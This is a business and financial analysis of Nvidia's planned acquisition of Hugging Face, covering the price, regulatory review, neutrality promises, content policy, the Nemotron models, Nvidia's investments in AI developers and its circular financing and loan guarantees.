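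*Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Reflection has made fine-tuning easier by publishing Beam's post-training recipes as well as its weights. The recipes help legitimate users, but they also help people who want to train away the model's refusals. Retraining a model with 501 billion parameters takes skill and expensive hardware, which is some obstacle, but a well-funded group could rent the hardware for a few days.

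The risk also depends on what a model can do. Beam is skilled at writing code and operating a computer, which is useful for finding, fixing and exploiting security flaws. Its low scores on long professional assignments suggest that it would struggle to carry out a complicated plan alone, though a person could direct it step by step or connect it to other tools.

If someone finds a serious problem, Reflection can publish a corrected version and ask hosts to switch, but it cannot force them to. The Apache licence is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms, so people who already have Beam 1.0 can keep using, changing and sharing it.

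## What does Nvidia gain and promise in buying Hugging Face?

Most developers that give away a model's weights use Hugging Face to store the files and help people find them. Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded the company in 2016 to make a chatbot for teenagers, and turned to hosting models when their software for language models proved more popular than the chatbot. By September 2026 more than 18 million people used the site, according to Huang's announcement of the purchase. It held more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and more than 200,000 companies used it to find, test and run models.

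### One model's path through the site

Suppose a small lab has trained a model that translates Portuguese contracts. It opens a free Hugging Face account and creates a repository, an online folder that records every change. It uploads the model's weights, along with a file that describes how the model's layers fit together and a "model card" that covers its purpose, training, limits and licence. Software scans the files for malware, but nobody at Hugging Face has to approve the upload.

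Users can filter models on the site by the labels on their cards. An engineer at a law firm, for example, can cut 3 million models to a short list of translation models that handle Portuguese and allow commercial use. Each entry shows recent downloads and "likes", and the list usually puts currently popular models first, so an engineer with thirty candidates will probably try the first few.

The engineer downloads the model by writing a few lines of code with Transformers, Hugging Face's free software library, which also loads the model onto the machine's chip. Other people may then publish compressed versions for smaller computers, or versions fine-tuned for Spanish, and the site links them to the original.

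So far nobody has paid anything. Hugging Face earns money when the law firm wants more than the files. The firm can rent a machine through the site to run the model, choosing the cloud company and the type of chip, or send its requests through the site to an outside hosting company. Businesses also pay subscriptions for private storage, access controls and support. The laboratory that trained the model gets no share of this. Forlini (2026), in Fortune's newsletter on the day of the announcement, included this complaint from Eric Hartford, a developer known for fine-tuning open models to refuse fewer requests.

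Free downloads are also expensive to provide. The weights of Reflection's Beam take up about 501 gigabytes. Assuming the host pays one cent to send each gigabyte, a full download costs it about $5, and a thousand cost about $5,000.

Buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia the main site for distributing models, but no rights over the models other developers have uploaded, because those developers keep their copyright and set the licences. Nvidia calls itself the site's largest contributor, yet its 500 or so models are only about one in every 6,000 there.

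### The price, and whether the deal has closed

Nvidia signed the agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000 on 2 September 2026 and announced it the next day. The price is 100,000 times 129,303, the number assigned to the hugging-face emoji in the Unicode character standard. Presumably the two sides agreed on roughly $12.9 billion and then chose the exact amount as a joke.

Nvidia would pay about $11.9 billion for Hugging Face and grant up to $1 billion in shares to employees who move to Nvidia, to encourage them to stay. These figures come from The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*, which summarises Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

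The announced price is 2.9 times the $4.5 billion valuation at which Hugging Face last raised money, in 2023. A week before the announcement, Fortune (2026) put the company's revenue at roughly $150 million a year and reported that it described itself as close to profitable. At that revenue, the price is about 86 times annual revenue, the same multiple that Stanciuc (2026) calculated for The Next Web in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. Without the employees' shares, the multiple is 79. Both multiples are approximate because Hugging Face is private and does not have to publish accounts. The full price would be 99 times revenue if revenue were $130 million, and 76 times if it were $170 million.

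An investor would pay this much for the subscriptions and rented machines alone only if they expected those businesses to grow enormously. The analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that the price reflected scarcity, since there is no second Hugging Face to buy. Unlike most buyers, Nvidia can also earn the money back by selling more hardware. At its gross margin of 74.8%, about $17.3 billion of extra hardware sales would cover the price, before other costs. Spread over five years, that is about 0.75% of Nvidia's revenue at its October 2026 rate, an increase too small for anyone outside the company to detect.

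The purchase had not closed by 4 December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's October article *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Hugging Face remains a separate company until the deal closes, and Nvidia's promises about how it will run the site are still untested.

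### Why the founders sold

In 2025 Nvidia offered to invest $500 million in Hugging Face at a $7 billion valuation. Hugging Face refused, reportedly to avoid having one investor with too much influence. Its chief executive, Delangue, had also called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*, HotHardware). About a year later he agreed to sell the whole company to Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips.

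The founders explain the sale as a way to grow. Delangue told reporters that he wanted to go from 18 million users to 100 million "AI builders" within a few years. Nvidia can supply the money and infrastructure for that, as analyst Melissa Otto also said in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Hugging Face, with $150 million of revenue, would struggle to serve five times as many people by itself, given what free downloads cost. According to Huang, Delangue approached Nvidia. The German broadcaster DW reported that all three founders and the entire staff would join Nvidia and that Delangue meant to go on running the platform independently.

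This explains why Hugging Face wanted a rich backer, but not why the backer had to own it, since a minority investor could also have paid for bandwidth. The price probably mattered, because shareholders would receive 1.7 times the valuation that the company had refused a year before. Salesforce, the business software company that led the 2023 round, had also reportedly tried to buy Hugging Face first, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). If the founders had concluded that somebody would end up owning the company, they only had to choose the owner that would harm it least.

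### What distribution and usage data are worth

One analyst, Ellerbroek, estimated for Axios that seven companies account for about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. Several of them are designing their own chips. The 200,000 companies on Hugging Face are mostly much smaller, and many of them will have to decide where to run a model. A law firm that finds a translation model on the site, for example, also sees a button for renting a machine to run it, and whoever runs the site decides which machines appear there and in what order.

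Hugging Face also collects information that Nvidia cannot easily get elsewhere. Download totals for public models are visible to anyone, but Hugging Face can also see which accounts are behind them. It can see, for example, that a bank has downloaded four large models in a week, tried two of them on rented machines and chosen a rival's chip for the second. Users can also list the hardware they own, so that the site can show which versions of a model will fit. Nvidia's sales staff could use this data to identify likely customers and the competitors each is considering.

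Nvidia's engineers would also find uses for Hugging Face's records. A chip takes years to design, and its designers have to guess what models will look like when it goes on sale. If developers began to favour a new kind of layer, the records might show this months before chip orders did. Nvidia could then at least adjust its software quickly, while its rivals would have only the public totals.

The records are incomplete because Hugging Face can't see how a model is used after someone downloads it. Download counts don't reliably measure use, since a large company may download a model once, store it internally and run it on thousands of GPUs, while a student's faulty program may download the same model every night. The data is probably best on small and medium-sized businesses that rent machines through the site, which are also the customers Nvidia knows least about.

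### Huang's promises and who could enforce them

Huang promised that Hugging Face users would not need Nvidia's hardware and could keep using rival chips. He also said that the site would keep supporting models "from every model builder" and that developers could still choose among clouds. He set no end date for these promises and named no outside body to hear complaints.

Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page on a small site that tracks executives' public statements, compares these promises with Nvidia's SEC filing. In the filing, Nvidia commits to keeping the platform open, letting people upload and download what they choose, and supporting "other silicon vendors". Huang's promise that Nvidia's computing will never be required appears on his social media account and Nvidia's blog, but not in the filing.

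A promise in an SEC filing carries somewhat more weight, because a company that misleads investors there can end up in court. But the filing protects investors, and using the site would not by itself entitle a developer to sue if its model dropped in the search results, or a chip maker to sue if its products became harder to select.

The promise **not to require Nvidia's computing** is the easiest to check. Anyone can try to run a model from the site on an AMD chip or a Google TPU, and if the site refused, the news would be out within hours. Default settings could weaken the promise without breaking it. In a hypothetical week, 1,000 customers rent a machine, of whom 300 choose a chip deliberately and 700 accept the default. If Nvidia changed the default from the cheapest suitable chip to its own, it could gain up to 700 customers, who would still be free to choose another. Free credits for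 Nvidia machines would work in a similar way. A rival could document the change by opening the form from a new account, but would find it harder to prove bias, because developers usually write and test their models on Nvidia's GPUs first and the default might often be good advice.

**Support for every model builder.** Nvidia publishes models too, so as the owner of Hugging Face it would be ranking its own work against that of competitors. A developer would notice at once if the site rejected its files, but would have more trouble noticing a drop from third place to thirtieth, and even more trouble showing the cause. Rankings by likes are easy to audit because anyone can count the likes. EconoTimes reported that Qwen3.8-27B, a model from China's Alibaba, became the most-liked model on the site in September 2026, after collecting more than 13,000 likes in its first month. A list of "recommended"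 or "trending" models is harder to audit because it depends on a formula, and outsiders see only the resulting order.

The weak point in Nvidia's promise to support rival chips and clouds is that the support could come late. Hugging Face maintains add-on software that adapts models to chips from Intel, AMD, Amazon and others, and somebody has to update it when a new kind of model appears. If a model worked on Nvidia's GPUs on the day of its release and on AMD's eight weeks later, the site would support both, but developers release new models so often that many users would have moved on by then. Outsiders could spot this kind of neglect, since the code is public and shows who changed what and when. AMD could write the missing code itself, although it might then have to wait for Hugging Face's staff to review it. The filing does not name any "other silicon vendors", so Nvidia could also drop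 a small chip maker, keep AMD and Intel, and still claim to have kept its word.

None of these promises covers equal treatment. Inside the Suits proposes checking, a year after the deal is completed, whether people can still upload, download and serve a model built for AMD or Intel chips "on equal footing". That is a sensible test, but Huang did not promise that much. EconoTimes also goes further than the wording of Huang's post when it says that, under the plan, the platform would not prioritise Nvidia's hardware.

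The largest omission from Huang's post is usage data. Outsiders would have almost no way to find out if an Nvidia salesperson had read a report on a customer's downloads. A credible commitment would need a written rule on who at Nvidia may see account-level records, and an auditor with access to the logs.

With no outside enforcer, much depends on the people in charge, who can change quickly, as they did in November. After Huang resigned, Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described uncertainty about Nvidia's strategy, because he had personally championed open models. He had co-written an open letter defending them that summer. Delangue responded to the resignation by restating his own commitment to open source. NVIDIA announced that its board had reinstated Huang on 23 November, with immediate effect. Delangue has since said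 that the upheaval did not stop the purchase.

Delangue could resist a change of policy from inside the company or resign in protest. His influence will probably be greatest in the first years, when Nvidia needs the team and his departure would alarm users. But the $1 billion in retention shares gives staff a reason not to resign.

Users can also punish Nvidia for bias by leaving Hugging Face. A developer can put a model's weights on another site in an afternoon, and many Chinese developers already use Alibaba's similar platform, ModelScope. Moving the whole community is much harder, because so many programs fetch their models from Hugging Face by name and developers upload where the users are. Small biases probably wouldn't drive many people away, but a blatant one might, and the site Nvidia spent $12.93 billion on is valuable because so many people use it. Channel Insider's *Nvidia Buys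 Hugging Face in $12.9 Billion AI Deal* calls the neutrality pledge strategically important for both companies. The risk of losing users gives Nvidia good reason to keep the site open, but less reason to keep it perfectly fair.

### Rivals with a share in the sale

Nvidia's competitors have mixed interests in the deal. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in Hugging Face in 2023, as did Google and Amazon, which design custom AI chips. If they still hold their shares, they will receive part of the $11.9 billion. That gives them a small reason to want the deal to close, but the money is minor for companies of their size, and they have more reason to fear how the deal may affect their chip businesses.

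StorageReview notes that Nvidia also invested in the 2023 round. Hugging Face was unusually neutral then, because most of the big chip makers owned a little of it and none controlled it. The purchase would end that arrangement. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports that Nvidia answered the Justice Department's concern by saying Hugging Face will work with other cloud and chip providers. This responds to the fear of exclusion but not to the subtler worries about ranking, timing and data.

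Developers who upload models have less to gain than the rival chip makers. Their free work made the site valuable, and they own none of it. Hartford's complaint applied before the sale too, but it is stronger now that the site has a price. The $12.93 billion price averages about $4,300 for each of the 3 million models, but the average is a poor guide to what any one model is worth because a few thousand models attract nearly all the users.

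### Rules on harmful models

Hugging Face's content policy bans, among other things, illegal material, malware, sexual content involving minors and sexual images of people who have not consented to them. The company mostly enforces the policy after models are uploaded. Users report a model, and staff can ask the uploader to change it, label it as unsuitable for some audiences, restrict access or remove it. Developers can also "gate" their own models, so people must accept conditions or identify themselves before downloading the files.

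The best-known case dates from June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, had trained a model on several years of posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for racist abuse, and uploaded it. Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled downloads, but by then people had copies, and the model kept circulating elsewhere. Disabling downloads probably stops only casual users.

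The policy allows a wide range of models. The site hosts many versions of popular models that have been retrained to stop refusing requests, and it does not ban them for that alone. Huang's announcement did not change this. It mentions safety once, in a list of things Nvidia's engineers could help improve, along with reliability and model evaluation.

Nvidia's ownership would still make enforcement more delicate. In its filing, Nvidia promises that people can upload the models "they choose", which can only mean models that the content policy allows, and Nvidia would control that policy. If the site removed a competitor's model as unsafe, outsiders would want to know whether Nvidia's own models had faced the same test. Nvidia would be answerable for whatever people found on the site if it removed nothing, and its wealth would make it a more tempting target for lawsuits and politicians than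 a start-up.

Government restrictions may prevent Nvidia from keeping Huang's promise to support every model builder. Nvidia warns investors in its filing that some groups are lobbying for tighter controls on open-source AI, and that many important open models come from China. If the United States banned the distribution of Chinese models, Hugging Face would have to take down some of its most popular files.

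## Which models does Nvidia build, and which developers does it fund?

By Huang's count, Nvidia had put about 500 models and more than 250 datasets on Hugging Face when it agreed to buy the site. The models include Cosmos, which generates video of physical scenes for training robots and cars, and GR00T, which controls humanoid robots. The Nemotron family consists mainly of language models, which compete with Reflection's Beam.

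### The Nemotron models

Nvidia introduced the third generation, Nemotron 3, in the quarter that ended in January 2026. It comes in three sizes, Nano, Super and Ultra, all mixture-of-experts models. Nano has about 30 billion parameters and uses roughly 3 billion for each token. Super has 120 billion, with 12 billion active. When Nvidia announced the family, it described Ultra as having about 500 billion parameters, with up to 50 billion active. Beam is about as large as Ultra in total but has only 23 billion active parameters, so it needs roughly half as much computation per token.

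Nvidia designed Nemotron 3 to process long texts with less computation. In a standard language model, the attention layers do more work for each new token as the text gets longer. Nemotron 3 replaces most of them with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it with each token, so their work per token stays the same. Because the summary can lose details, such as the exact wording of a clause 200 pages back, Nvidia kept some attention layers to look them up.

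The two larger models also suit Nvidia's hardware, because Nvidia trained them largely in a 4-bit number format that its recent Blackwell chips can process directly. At 4 bits each, 500 billion parameters take up about 250 gigabytes, half as much as at 8 bits. Owners of other chips can convert the weights to a format their hardware supports, but they may lose some speed.

Nvidia publishes more of its work than Reflection does. Along with the weights, it has released training software, practice environments for reinforcement learning and about 3 trillion tokens of training data, while Reflection planned to keep its datasets private. Nvidia holds back data it has no right to redistribute, so Nemotron may fall short of the strictest definitions of open source. Nvidia released Nano and Super under its own licences, which allow commercial use and modification but are less familiar to customers'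 lawyers than Beam's Apache licence.

Nemotron performs poorly on difficult work, as Ultra's near-zero scores in Surge AI's tests showed. Lack of money does not explain the scores. In its quarterly report for the period to 26 July 2026, Nvidia disclosed $29 billion of future commitments to rent cloud capacity for its own research. It will use the capacity to develop Nemotron, Cosmos, GR00T and software for self-driving vehicles. About $8 billion of the commitments are for the fiscal year ending in January 2028, more than four times what Reflection would pay SpaceX in a year. Nvidia does not say how much will go to Nemotron.

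Reflection would therefore add little to Nvidia's computing capacity. It would mainly bring a team of about 230 people who know how to run reinforcement learning at very large scale and who made Beam somewhat better than Ultra with fewer active parameters. Nvidia can already build on Beam, since the licence allows anyone to.

Nvidia can also work with such teams without buying them. In March 2026 it announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies, including Reflection, Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab, that would help develop open models. For the first project, Nvidia and Mistral would train a base model together, publish it and use it as the foundation for Nemotron 4. A base model is the result of pretraining, before a developer teaches it to follow instructions or carry out tasks, so each partner can turn the same one into a different product. Nvidia gets help from outside researchers,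 but they still work for other companies and can put their best ideas into their employers' models.

### Nvidia's stakes in other developers

Nvidia has invested in developers of both open and closed models. The table lists the main deals and includes Reflection for comparison. Many of the headline figures are the most that Nvidia might invest if certain conditions are met. Large data centres are measured by the electrical power they can draw, in gigawatts.

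| Developer | Main type of model | Date and form | Nvidia's announced or reported amount | Money paid | Linked computing deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | September 2025, letter of intent to buy shares | Up to $100 billion | None; a smaller deal replaced it | At least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
| OpenAI | Closed | February 2026, shares | $30 billion | Probably less than $18 billion by late April 2026 | 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
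| Anthropic | Closed | November 2025, shares | Up to $10 billion | Part by February 2026 | Up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems at first |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Mostly closed | January 2026, shares | Up to $2 billion, as reported | Amount undisclosed | Leases on Nvidia chips, as reported |
| Mistral | Open and closed | September 2025, shares | Undisclosed part of a €1.7 billion round | Amount undisclosed | None tied to the round; Mistral buys Nvidia chips for its own data centres |
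| Thinking Machines Lab | Open | July 2025 and March 2026, shares | Undisclosed; "significant" in March | Amount undisclosed | At least 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems |
| Cohere | Open and closed | August 2025, shares | Undisclosed part of a $500 million round | Amount undisclosed | None announced |
| Reflection AI | Open | October 2025, shares | $800 million | $800 million | Rents Nvidia machines from SpaceX and Nebius |

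Announced investments can change greatly, as Nvidia's in OpenAI did. Under the 2025 letter of intent, which Nvidia listed among the highlights of its results that November, Nvidia would have invested up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems. That plan broke down, and in February 2026 OpenAI instead announced a $110 billion funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia never agreed to invest the two amounts combined, which would total $130 billion.

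Nvidia's accounts suggest that it did not pay OpenAI the $30 billion at once. Its net additions to holdings in private companies were $31.0 billion in the six months to 26 July, including $13.1 billion in the last three months, leaving $17.9 billion for the quarter to 26 April. To have paid OpenAI in full by July, Nvidia would have had to invest almost nothing in other private companies, which is unlikely.

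In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic also made an initial commitment of up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia-based computing. According to the investment platform Longport, Anthropic had not adopted Nvidia's architecture before. The $30 billion goes to Microsoft, which has to pay for buildings and electricity as well as chips, so it should not be counted as Nvidia's revenue.

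xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and its investors received SpaceX shares. Bloomberg had reported in October 2025 that Nvidia would put up to $2 billion into a financing in which a separate company bought Nvidia chips and leased them to xAI. Investors and lenders would own the chips through that company, so they could recover some of their money by leasing them to somebody else if xAI stopped paying. xAI named Nvidia as an investor when it closed a $20 billion round in January, but did not publish Nvidia's share.

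Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab are the closest comparisons to Reflection, because both publish the weights of large models. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led Mistral's 2025 round with €1.3 billion, which left at most €400 million for Nvidia and the other investors combined. Nvidia therefore put considerably more into Reflection that autumn than into Mistral. Nvidia's March investment in Thinking Machines could be larger than either, since Thinking Machines agreed to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin systems.

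Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*, reports that Nvidia bought $58.1 billion of other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly twelve times the $4.95 billion it bought in the same period a year earlier. It made about $15.7 billion of the 2026 purchases in the last three months. The total includes shares in suppliers, cloud companies and firms that finance data centres, and Nvidia does not publish a separate figure for model developers.

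In July, Nvidia had commitments, subject to conditions, to invest another $25 billion in "AI model makers, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies". Of this, $18 billion was due by the end of January 2027. The $25 billion probably includes the unpaid part of Nvidia's investment in OpenAI.

### The $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI

Nvidia's largest financial backing for a model developer is a guarantee of up to $105 billion. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to support an OpenAI affiliate's leases at a data-centre site in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy is building about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. If the affiliate defaults in certain ways, Nvidia has to cover defined parts of the rent and power bills.

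SB Energy is borrowing billions to build for a single tenant, OpenAI, and needs to show its lenders that the rent will arrive for 20 years. OpenAI lacks the credit rating to reassure them, while Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter, according to its results. Nvidia's promise to back the leases makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow and gives OpenAI a site it might not otherwise have been able to rent. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions.

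Nvidia is not yet exposed to most of this risk. Each part of the guarantee generally takes effect when its lease starts, and Nvidia expects the first of nine construction phases in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. The amount at risk then shrinks over each lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia could also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts.

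Huang told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. At that rate, 4.25 gigawatts would bring Nvidia about $150 billion in sales. Nvidia would have to pay the full $105 billion only in a severe and lasting default, but that would probably happen during a general slump in AI, when its other business was also weak.

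### Circular financing, using Reflection as an example

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends money on the supplier's products. Suppose Nvidia invests $100 in a start-up, which spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gets its $100 back, but the chips cost about $25 to make at its current margin, so it ends up with $25 less in cash and shares that it bought for $100. Nvidia reports $100 of sales and $75 of gross profit.

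If the start-up does well, Nvidia has acquired the shares for the cost of making some chips. If it fails, Nvidia writes off $100 and is $25 worse off overall. The write-off appears under other income, where Nvidia records gains and losses on its investments, while the $100 stays in its past revenue. An investor who looks only at revenue would see a strong sale, even though no outside money was involved.

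Reflection's case is longer and less certain:

1. In October 2025 Nvidia paid $800 million for Reflection shares.
2. In June and July 2026 Reflection signed contracts to rent Nvidia machines from SpaceX and Nebius.
3. SpaceX and Nebius buy the machines from Nvidia or its distributors, usually before the tenant pays any rent.
4. The rent helps them repay what they spent and gives them a reason to order more.

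Nvidia's $800 million would cover just over five months of Reflection's rent to SpaceX, but nobody can tell how much of it went to rent, because it was mixed with Reflection's other money. Reflection received the investment eight months before it signed the SpaceX contract, together with $1.2 billion from others, and raised another $2.5 billion in between. It also had to pay salaries and rented ordinary processors from Google and Amazon.

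Nvidia's $800 million is about 17% of the $4.6 billion that FutureSearch estimates Reflection has raised. If each investor's share of Reflection's spending matches its share of the funding, Nvidia supplied about $26 million of each $150 million monthly payment to SpaceX. Part of that goes on electricity, buildings, staff and SpaceX's profit. If half of it, as an illustration, covers the cost of Nvidia's equipment, about $13 million of each payment is Nvidia's own money returning to it. Even if the whole payment went on Nvidia's chips, other investors would have supplied most of the money.

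If SpaceX bought the machines before Reflection agreed to rent them, Nvidia would have made that sale anyway. Reflection's rent can then increase Nvidia's revenue only by encouraging SpaceX to buy more machines, or by reassuring other data-centre owners that start-ups will rent theirs.

Nvidia also has financial ties to SpaceX and Nebius, which both rent computing capacity to Reflection. Its xAI shares became SpaceX shares, and in March 2026 it agreed to invest $2 billion in Nebius. If Reflection ran out of money and stopped paying them, Nvidia could lose money on its Reflection stake, its holdings in the two companies could fall slightly in value, and it could sell them fewer chips.

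Nvidia has more direct arrangements with some cloud companies. Under what it calls "AI cloud agreements", a cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment and Nvidia promises to rent capacity from it, which protects the company if it can't find enough other customers. If another customer offers a better price, the cloud company can sell the capacity to that customer instead, and Nvidia may receive a share of the revenue. Nvidia's promises stood at $36 billion in July. Osmonbekov reports that Kress put commitments to such companies at $32 billion in the October quarter, which would be consistent with other customers or Nvidia itself using up some of the capacity.

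### How much demand does Nvidia pay for?

Critics worry that Nvidia's support makes demand for its chips look stronger than it is. Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, says the circular flow of money makes it harder to judge how much Nvidia would sell without its own financing (Estrada, 2026, *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette*). This matters to more than Nvidia's shareholders, because suppliers build factories and utilities build power stations based on its orders.

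Nvidia's share purchases could account for roughly 20% of its revenue at most over the three quarters to October 2026. It spent $58.1 billion on shares in that period and had revenue of about $293.6 billion, going by its results for the July and October quarters. That limit assumes every dollar came back as chip orders within the same period. The true figure must be lower, because some of the money went to suppliers, some bought existing shares from other investors, and developers spend much of what they raise on other things.

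This limit leaves out borrowing, where the critics have a stronger case. A guarantee from Nvidia can make a large purchase possible while Nvidia pays nothing. An investment can have a similar effect if it persuades other investors to join. Under the original OpenAI plan, for example, Nvidia would have invested about $10 billion for each gigawatt and sold about $35 billion of equipment. OpenAI would have had to raise the other $25 billion elsewhere, plus the cost of the building, but lenders might have been more willing once Nvidia had committed.

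Nvidia's guarantees reached $118 billion by the October quarter, including $105 billion for the Ohio site. The rest had risen from $3.5 billion in July to about $13 billion. Estrada writes that Kress reportedly raised concerns internally in the spring about Nvidia's backing for loans to AI start-ups that buy its chips. She reportedly questioned how Nvidia chose the borrowers and valued the guarantees. Guarantees for young companies are hard to value because their cost depends on how likely the borrower is to default, and these companies have little history from which to estimate that.

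Nvidia also gives some large customers more time to pay. Those with good credit ratings can get between 90 days and a year for big data-centre projects. Between January and July 2026, the amount customers owed Nvidia rose by 64%, from $38.5 billion to $63.1 billion, while its quarterly revenue rose by 41%. Longer payment terms would produce this pattern, but so would a rush of deliveries near the end of the quarter. These buyers still have to pay in full, so the credit mostly affects when they order.

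In November, Reuters reported that the SEC was examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia. The investigation's precise focus is unclear, and it does not show that Nvidia did anything wrong. Circular financing is generally legal if a company accounts for it properly and discloses what investors need to know.

### Losses on both sides

James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, made a different criticism from Osmonbekov's. He called Nvidia "double exposed" because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its stakes in AI companies. Ordinary investors try to limit this kind of risk by diversifying, but Nvidia has invested its profits from AI in more AI companies.

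Nvidia's investments would make a slump worse, but most of the damage would come from its chip business. At the end of July, Nvidia had about $48 billion of shares in listed companies and roughly $44 billion in private ones. If all of these lost half their value, Nvidia would lose about $46 billion, less than it earned in the October quarter. If its revenue fell by a third from the October rate, it would lose more than $150 billion of sales a year. The guarantees could change this balance once the Ohio leases start.

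The value of Nvidia's stakes partly reflects the boom. When a new funding round raises the price of a private company's shares, Nvidia records a gain even if nobody has bought its stake at that price. By July, it had accumulated $9.1 billion of such gains on holdings it still owned. In the October quarter, its equity investments brought a net gain of $1.8 billion, even after a $1 billion loss on private holdings. Gains of this size are small compared with Nvidia's operating income of $77.5 billion.

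### Nvidia's defence

Huang rejected the idea that Nvidia invests to create its own sales. According to Longport's summary, he said in November 2025 that Nvidia invested in OpenAI and Anthropic to cooperate more closely on technology, own part of "once-in-a-generation" companies, and widen the use of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its chips. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand for AI* (2025) also quotes him stressing the range of developers Nvidia supplies: "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI".

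These may well be Nvidia's real motives, but they do not answer the criticism, because an investment can be technically useful and profitable and still increase the investor's sales. Judging demand requires knowing whether the developers would have bought as many chips with money from other investors.

The range of Nvidia's buyers is a better argument. With its July-quarter results, Nvidia argued that demand now came from many AI labs rather than just one. The largest cloud companies also pay for most of their chips with money from profitable businesses, and Nvidia does not need to lend to them. This makes it hard to believe that Nvidia has manufactured the boom. It is less reassuring about the labs, because Nvidia has invested in many of them and some of the cloud companies' orders depend on what those labs can afford to rent.

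The best evidence would come from a reduction in Nvidia's support. A developer with enough paying customers could replace Nvidia's money with its own revenue or ordinary loans, while one that depended on Nvidia would have to cut its orders. Kress told analysts on 17 November that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees" and would be "disciplined and selective in our support". Reflection would be among the first affected because of its large monthly bill from SpaceX.

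## Why would a chip maker want to own model developers?

The commentators who concluded in October 2026 that Nvidia wanted to own models had little direct evidence of its motives. The fullest version of their argument is in *英伟达加码布局开放AI模型，据悉正洽谈收购Reflection AI* (2026), which the Chinese news agency Cailian Press supplied to the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) the day after the *Financial Times* report. Cailian Press cited unnamed people in the industry who thought Reflection could make up for Nvidia's lack of a frontier model, since Nemotron is not at that level, and unnamed analysts who expected a purchase to strengthen Nvidia's vertical integration, meaning its control of successive stages of one business, here chips and models.

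*Nvidia Is in Talks to Buy America's Answer to DeepSeek* (2026), an unsigned article in The Business Index newsletter, said of Nvidia, "The world's favourite shovel seller wants a piece of the gold mine." It warned that Reflection's open alternative might come with conditions.

Both articles infer a motive from Nvidia's deals. A month earlier, the analyst Kerravala (2026) had drawn an almost equally strong conclusion in *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models*, calling the purchase proof that Nvidia was no longer just a chip company. Kerravala's evidence was that businesses depend on Hugging Face to choose and run open models, and that the site had too little money for that role. This is a reason to own a distribution platform, but it has little bearing on whether Nvidia should own a developer like Reflection.

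Nvidia's own statements are more cautious. According to 凤凰网, Huang said in July that the United States must build its own open AI ecosystem. But when Nvidia announced the Hugging Face deal, he told CNBC, "I recommend that people use closed models as much as they can", because they were very good and ready to use. *Nvidia Buys the 'Home Shelf' of Open AI, Hugging Face* (Parekh, 2026) quotes the interview, in which Huang added that Nvidia's staff used other companies' coding tools. This advice is odd because Nvidia is about to sell models in competition with those companies, though Huang also had good reason not to offend large customers.

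### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

Models and chips are complements, so if one becomes cheaper or better, people want more of the other. A chip maker can therefore profit from a model it gives away.

Suppose a buyer has a fixed budget of $100 and pays $60 to use a model and $40 for computing, half of which goes to Nvidia. If the model becomes free and the buyer spends the whole $100 on computing, Nvidia's sales to this buyer rise from $20 to $50, assuming its share stays the same. At Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8%, the extra $30 yields about $22 of gross profit, which is the most it could spend per buyer on making the model free without losing money.

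The result depends heavily on how the buyer uses the saving and how the closed model's developer had been using its $60. Developers spend much of their income on computing to train their next models, so some of that $60 was already reaching Nvidia.

| What happens when the model becomes free | Total computing spending | Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer spends the saving on computing | $40 → $100 | $20 → $50 |
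| The buyer keeps the saving | $40 → $40 | $20 → $20 |
| The buyer spends the saving on computing, but moves all of it to Google's TPUs | $40 → $100 | $20 → $0 |
| The buyer spends the saving on computing, but the closed developer had spent $30 of its $60 on computing | $70 → $100 | $35 → $50 |
| The buyer keeps the saving, and the closed developer had spent $30 of its $60 on computing | $70 → $40 | $35 → $20 |

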